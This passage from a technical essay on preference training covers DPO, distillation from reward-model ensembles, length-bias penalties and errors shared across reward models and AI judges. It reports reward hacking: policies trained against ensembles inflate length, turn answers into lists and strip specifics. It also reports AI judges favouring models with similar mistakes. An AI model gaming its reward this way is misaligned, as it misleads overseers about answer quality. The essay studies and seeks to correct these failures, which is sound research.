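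A developer who can sort pairs by length could more simply balance the training set. The 20% set contains a balanced subset of up to 12,000 pairs, in which the longer summary wins half the time. Fisch and colleagues do not report training DPO, or a single teacher, on such a subset, so it is unclear how much of e-DPO's gain comes from combining teachers and how much from including some trained on less skewed data.

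### Dialogue without a planted bias

Fisch and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues without changing the proportions. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model, judged the responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
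| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

The improvements, which the paper calls modest but consistent, are small enough to be hard to distinguish from noise. The paper does not give the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the 2.8-point lead of e-DPO over DPO would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, and such a lead would need roughly 4,700 prompts to be significant at the 5% level. The gap between 65.8% and 64.2% would need about 6,800 prompts if the two sets of comparisons were independent, or fewer if both policies tend to win on the same prompts. These calculations leave out variation between training runs and any bias in the judge.

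Single-teacher distillation won against DPO exactly as often as it lost. Distillation also had no clear advantage at 60% in the summary experiment. These results suggest that it makes little difference when the training pairs already resemble the ones that matter. Sun and colleagues even found DPO ahead in their controlled comparison, which had correct labels and no shift.

### Removing length bias directly

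If a developer knows that length is the problem, a small change to the DPO loss can address it without any teacher. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in the training objective. The usual derivation then gives the loss

−log σ(d + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. A longer winner contributes a weaker update than under DPO, and a shorter winner a stronger one.

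In the earlier example, judges give the longer answer a bonus of 2 points, so the labels imply a difference of −0.8 for the shorter answer instead of the true 1.2. If α times the difference in length equals 2, the corrected loss is lowest where d − 2 = −0.8, so with many labels the policy learns the true difference, d = 1.2.

However, the penalty has to match the bias, so the developer has to know the bias's direction as well as its size. If the judges did not favour longer answers, the same penalty would turn a longer answer's true lead of 1.2 into a deficit of 0.8. In the training sets where shorter summaries usually won, the policy already learns to write too briefly, and a positive α would make this worse. The developer would need a negative α instead.

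Park and colleagues tested the penalty on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries with their original labels. In the dialogue data, preferred responses were only 5% longer on average than dispreferred ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. Length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in DPO's implicit reward on the policies' own responses. It had little or no correlation with that reward on responses from the dataset, so a check on held-out pairs would have missed the problem.

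GPT-4 compared 256 responses from each policy with the preferred responses in the dataset. At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. It also let a policy move further from the reference model without writing longer answers. Answers from penalised policies with a small β matched the length of DPO's answers at β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. The equal-length comparisons are more informative because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

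The penalty also let the policy keep improving for longer. On the dialogues with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass and reached its best win rate there. With the penalty, the win rate kept rising over two passes. The final policy won more often than DPO's, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO learns the easy feature, length, and then fails to learn subtler ones.

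*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood, to separate the effect of extra length from that of content. It reports better performance with outputs 10 to 40% shorter. Neither paper tests its method on training sets like those of Fisch and colleagues, so their results can't show whether a direct correction would beat e-DPO there. A correction for length takes far less compute than five teachers, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that it needs an explicit penalty function and may not help with other biases.

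### Later tests of distillation

A limited search found no replication of the planted-bias experiment as of 2026. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) used e-DPO as a baseline for their own method, DRDO, but did not plant a length bias. They trained three teachers that differed only in the random starting values of the output layer.

They trained Phi-3-mini on the Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o judge its summaries of news articles. Human-written summaries beat e-DPO's in 54.4% of about 1,000 comparisons and DPO's in 58.5%. This favours e-DPO, but the difference is just short of significance at the 5% level if the comparisons are independent. Comparisons with DRDO on the same articles showed no consistent order between e-DPO and DPO. On AlpacaEval, DRDO won 62.0% of comparisons with e-DPO and 61.6% with DPO, so e-DPO again had no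 visible advantage. Like the results for the checkpoint ensemble, these results suggest that teachers that differ only by accident add little.

DRDO also distils a teacher, but it gives the policy an extra output layer that learns to reproduce the teacher's score differences, while a second loss trains the response probabilities on the labels. On the news articles, DRDO won 80.9% of comparisons with e-DPO after training on pairs with high annotator confidence and dissimilar summaries, and 79.0% after training on pairs with low confidence and similar summaries. Nath and colleagues argue that e-DPO can push the odds of winner against loser to infinity on near-ties, but this would require a teacher with infinite score differences. Their practical objection is stronger. With an ensemble of three teachers, e-DPO needed roughly three times the resources to train that DRDO did, and its set of reward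 models needs careful construction.

A more recent extension distils preference probabilities instead of reward differences. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) relabelled Anthropic's dialogues with an oracle built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained an explicit preference model from the same starting checkpoint as the DPO policy. The preference model estimated the oracle's preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward did, and ranked newly generated responses more accurately.

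Their method, DP3O, trains the policy on these probabilities, much as NVIDIA's KL loss does, but mixes in the original labels to limit the harm from an inaccurate teacher. They report that it outperformed other offline methods and performed about as well as iterative DPO, with about 42% less training time. Their controlled experiment supports using an explicit teacher on ordinary dialogue data, but the data had no planted length bias, so the experiment does not test whether teachers with different biases help.

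## Errors that all the reward models share

Fisch and colleagues could train reward models with different length biases because they knew length was the misleading feature. A developer who doesn't know what is misleading may end up with reward models that all overrate the same responses. Taking the mean or minimum of their scores, or penalising disagreement between them, then helps little because the scores hardly differ.

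### Policies that exploited every member

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors shared by all the reward models in policies they had trained by reinforcement learning against the mean of five reward models. Each model had 770 million parameters and its own pretraining run. The researchers noted how the policies' responses had changed, then tracked each change during training for the whole ensemble and for individual members.

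About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and three of the five members had the same effect when used alone. Training against the ensemble also doubled the length of the Reddit summaries and the amount of text they shared with the original post. A third task rewarded news summaries for saying only what the article supports. Training against the ensemble or any single member quickly made those summaries shorter and removed most of their specifics, such as numbers.

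Shared labels explain part of this. In the Reddit data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, so every member could learn a small bonus for length and for copying. Suppose that five members add between 0.8 and 1.2 points for each doubling of length, although length has no value in itself. On training pairs whose lengths differ by 5%, the bonus is below 0.1 and hardly matters. But if the policy doubles the length of its summaries, the mean bonus is 1.0, the minimum is 0.8, and the mean minus one standard deviation is 0.86, so all three rules reward the longer summary.

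The lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so they need another explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, to responses where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from their training examples.

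The factuality models had learned only to judge whether a text supports a statement, so none of them could penalise a summary for leaving things out. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that the article could contradict, so the models may not have been wrong by that standard.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

Let e_j be the error of reward model j on a response, meaning its score minus the true reward, with all scores on a common scale. Suppose each of the J errors has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of their sum consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so the variance of the mean's error is

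(1/J²) · (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Survey statisticians use the same formula for samples in which the respondents resemble each other.

| Average correlation ρ | 5 models | 20 models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | at most 5 |
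| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | at most 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | at most 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | at most 1.25 |

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6, averaging five models lowers the standard deviation of the error by only 18% relative to a single model, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. The five models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding fifteen more makes almost no difference.

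### Why disagreement does not measure the shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026, examine how such errors relate to disagreement. Suppose each error is the sum of a part c that all the models share and a part u_j that is specific to model j, and that these parts are independent. If disagreement is the variance of the J scores around their mean, then

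variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The shared part c appears only in the first formula. The table compares two five-model ensembles in which each model's error has variance 1.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Average disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

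The members of the second ensemble disagree ten times as much as those of the first, but their mean is far more accurate. A developer who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would wrongly choose the first.

Better statistics cannot solve this problem, because different true rewards can produce the same scores. Let q(y) be the true reward of response y and e_j(y) be model j's error, so that the model's score is q(y) + e_j(y). For any function h, a true reward of q(y) + h(y) with errors e_j(y) − h(y) would produce exactly the same scores.

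Suppose five reward models all score the longer answer about the sky 0.8 points above the shorter one. The longer answer may be better by 0.8, or the shorter one may be better by 1.2 while every model gives the longer one 2 extra points for length. The scores are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer needs either evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what the shared errors look like. Pessimistic training has the same limit, because its guarantee requires the true reward to be in the set of plausible reward models.

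Disagreement has also been a weak guide to error in practice. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement to choose which pairs of summaries to label. They trained ensembles from one pretrained model, varying the starting values of the last layer and the pairs used to train each member. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and requested a label for the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

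They then used labels from an oracle to measure the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 at best with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's average probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, so it was about as accurate overall as its confidence implied, but disagreement between its members gave little sign of which predictions were wrong.

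Disagreement can still help to choose training examples. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studied models that score the individual steps of a solution and found that ensemble disagreement and a single model's uncertainty complemented each other.

### How search magnifies the shared error

A policy does not meet the ensemble's errors at random. Best-of-n sampling, for example, favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage when a program picks the highest mean score among K candidates. They assume that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Let v be the variance of the mean's error (or, for errors that are not normal, a somewhat larger constant that bounds their tails). Apart from any constant that the ensemble adds to every response to the prompt, the expected overstatement of the chosen response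 is at most

√(2v log K).

The expected loss in true reward, compared with the best of the K candidates, is at most 2√(2v log K). A response can be chosen over a better one only if the difference between their errors is at least as large as the difference between their true rewards. The difference in errors cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the candidates, and on average each of those two errors lies within √(2v log K) of zero.

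The table gives the bound on the overstatement when σ = 1.

| Candidates K | One model | Five models, ρ = 0.6 | Five models, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Going from 10 to 10,000 candidates only doubles the bound. Five highly correlated models allow nearly as much overstatement as one.

These are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller. The assumption about tails is also strong, since a reward model that wildly overrates a rare kind of response would violate it. The result extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved given everything tried so far. Reinforcement learning may well break that condition, because the policy learns which responses the ensemble overrates, as it probably did with the doubled summaries.

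### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of one to four reward models from three families, built on DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral. Two language models with fewer than 1 billion parameters each wrote 32 candidates per prompt, and a Llama-based reward model outside the ensemble served as the true reward. Four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Going from one to four cut the average overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The loss compared with the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

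The figure of 1.5 may be too low. The preprint proves that if the model serving as the true reward makes errors, these enter the measured error of every ensemble member and look like a shared error. Suppose that model and four reward models all have independent errors with variance 1. The measured correlation between the four reward models' errors is then 0.5, and the four appear to be worth 1.6 independent models.

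Two outside standards can remove this distortion. A developer measures the members' errors once against each standard and takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The standards' errors cancel if they are independent of each other and of the members' errors. But good standards are hard to find. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as standards had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

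A second experiment avoided the difficulty by using school mathematics problems with known answers. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, and just 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. Using the mean score of five reward models to pick an answer gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single models averaged (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the other ways of combining the scores clearly beat the mean, including CARE, which tries to separate true quality from shared errors by making assumptions about their structure.

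Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that replaces the assumption about tails with a known range of scores. With only 80 pairs to estimate the error variance, the guarantee did not rule out any loss possible on the scale. It would need about 100,000 pairs to be useful. The preprint supports the claim that ensembles help a little and share much of their error, but only for small models and a few tasks.

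### Language models that make the same mistakes

Larger studies of language models also find correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
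|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make correct models appear to share an error. The same cautions apply to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found that all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer.

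Similar errors also bias AI judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. They measured how much each judge's mistakes overlapped with those of the model it was judging, beyond the overlap expected by chance given the two models' accuracies. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The overlap in mistakes grew as models became more capable.

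In the same paper, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels gained more when their mistakes differed from the weaker model's. In distillation, a reward-model teacher might likewise help a policy most when its errors differ from the policy's own, but the paper did not test this.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number of models to nine AI judges from seven families. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known answers, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, so the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and the 99.5% that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached.

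On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item, the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

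By the same measure, groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three such datasets. This comparison favours the humans because Kohli took their majority answer as correct. If most annotators made the same mistake, it would be treated as the correct answer, and a judge that avoided it would be marked wrong.

### Different families, outside checks and smaller steps

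Pretraining ensemble members separately clearly helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but choosing them from different companies' model families may add little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family left the panel equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than before. If a developer could cut the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20, nine judges would be equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2.

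Combining reward models from different families helps with some errors more than others. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models from five families on pairs of a good response and a copy of similar length with one flaw added. On one type of flaw involving fake or unsupported authority, six of the models ranked at least 83% of the pairs correctly and two ranked fewer than 45% correctly, so an ensemble could outvote the weak ones. All eight had some trouble when the flawed response left out necessary caveats. None ranked more than 77% of those pairs correctly, and one reached only 21%, although these averages don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs.

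Reward models from different families can still learn the same bias if they are trained on the same labels. Using different groups of annotators for different ensemble members may therefore matter as much as varying the pretrained models.

Only an outside check can detect an error shared by every member of the ensemble. The check has to use responses from the trained policy, because the shared errors may not show up on the original pairs. Suppose the ensemble scores the trained policy's answer above the starting model's on 90% of prompts, but people prefer it on only 50% of 200 prompts. The standard error of the human figure is about 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Where a task has checkable answers, verifying them with a program is better than asking people, because it avoids people's bias towards long or confident answers. However, a program cannot judge tact or clarity, and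 human checks will miss biases that people share with the reward models.

Simple counts can also reveal shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors by comparing the length, format and copied text of the policy's responses with those in the preference data. These statistics are very easy to compute, but a developer has to think of the right feature to count.

A small number of examples may be enough to reduce a shared error once someone has found it. Liu, Bo and colleagues took pairs in which a reward model scored the flawed response higher and computed how the model's internal representation differed between the two responses. They then edited the model's last layer to remove its sensitivity to those differences. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on the targeted flaws rose from about 62% to 86%, with little change elsewhere. The targeted flaws were all in professional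 topics, for which lawyers had written or revised the good responses, so the repair depended on outside knowledge of what a good response was.

Limiting how far the policy moves reduces the harm from undiscovered errors. A stronger KL penalty or fewer best-of-n candidates makes the policy less likely to reach responses that the whole ensemble overrates, and distillation on fixed pairs avoids searching through new responses during training. These limits also prevent some real improvement, and they protect least against errors that the policy can exploit with a small change. Park and colleagues saw answer length jump early in DPO training, which suggests that a limit loose enough to allow useful learning may still allow much longer answers.
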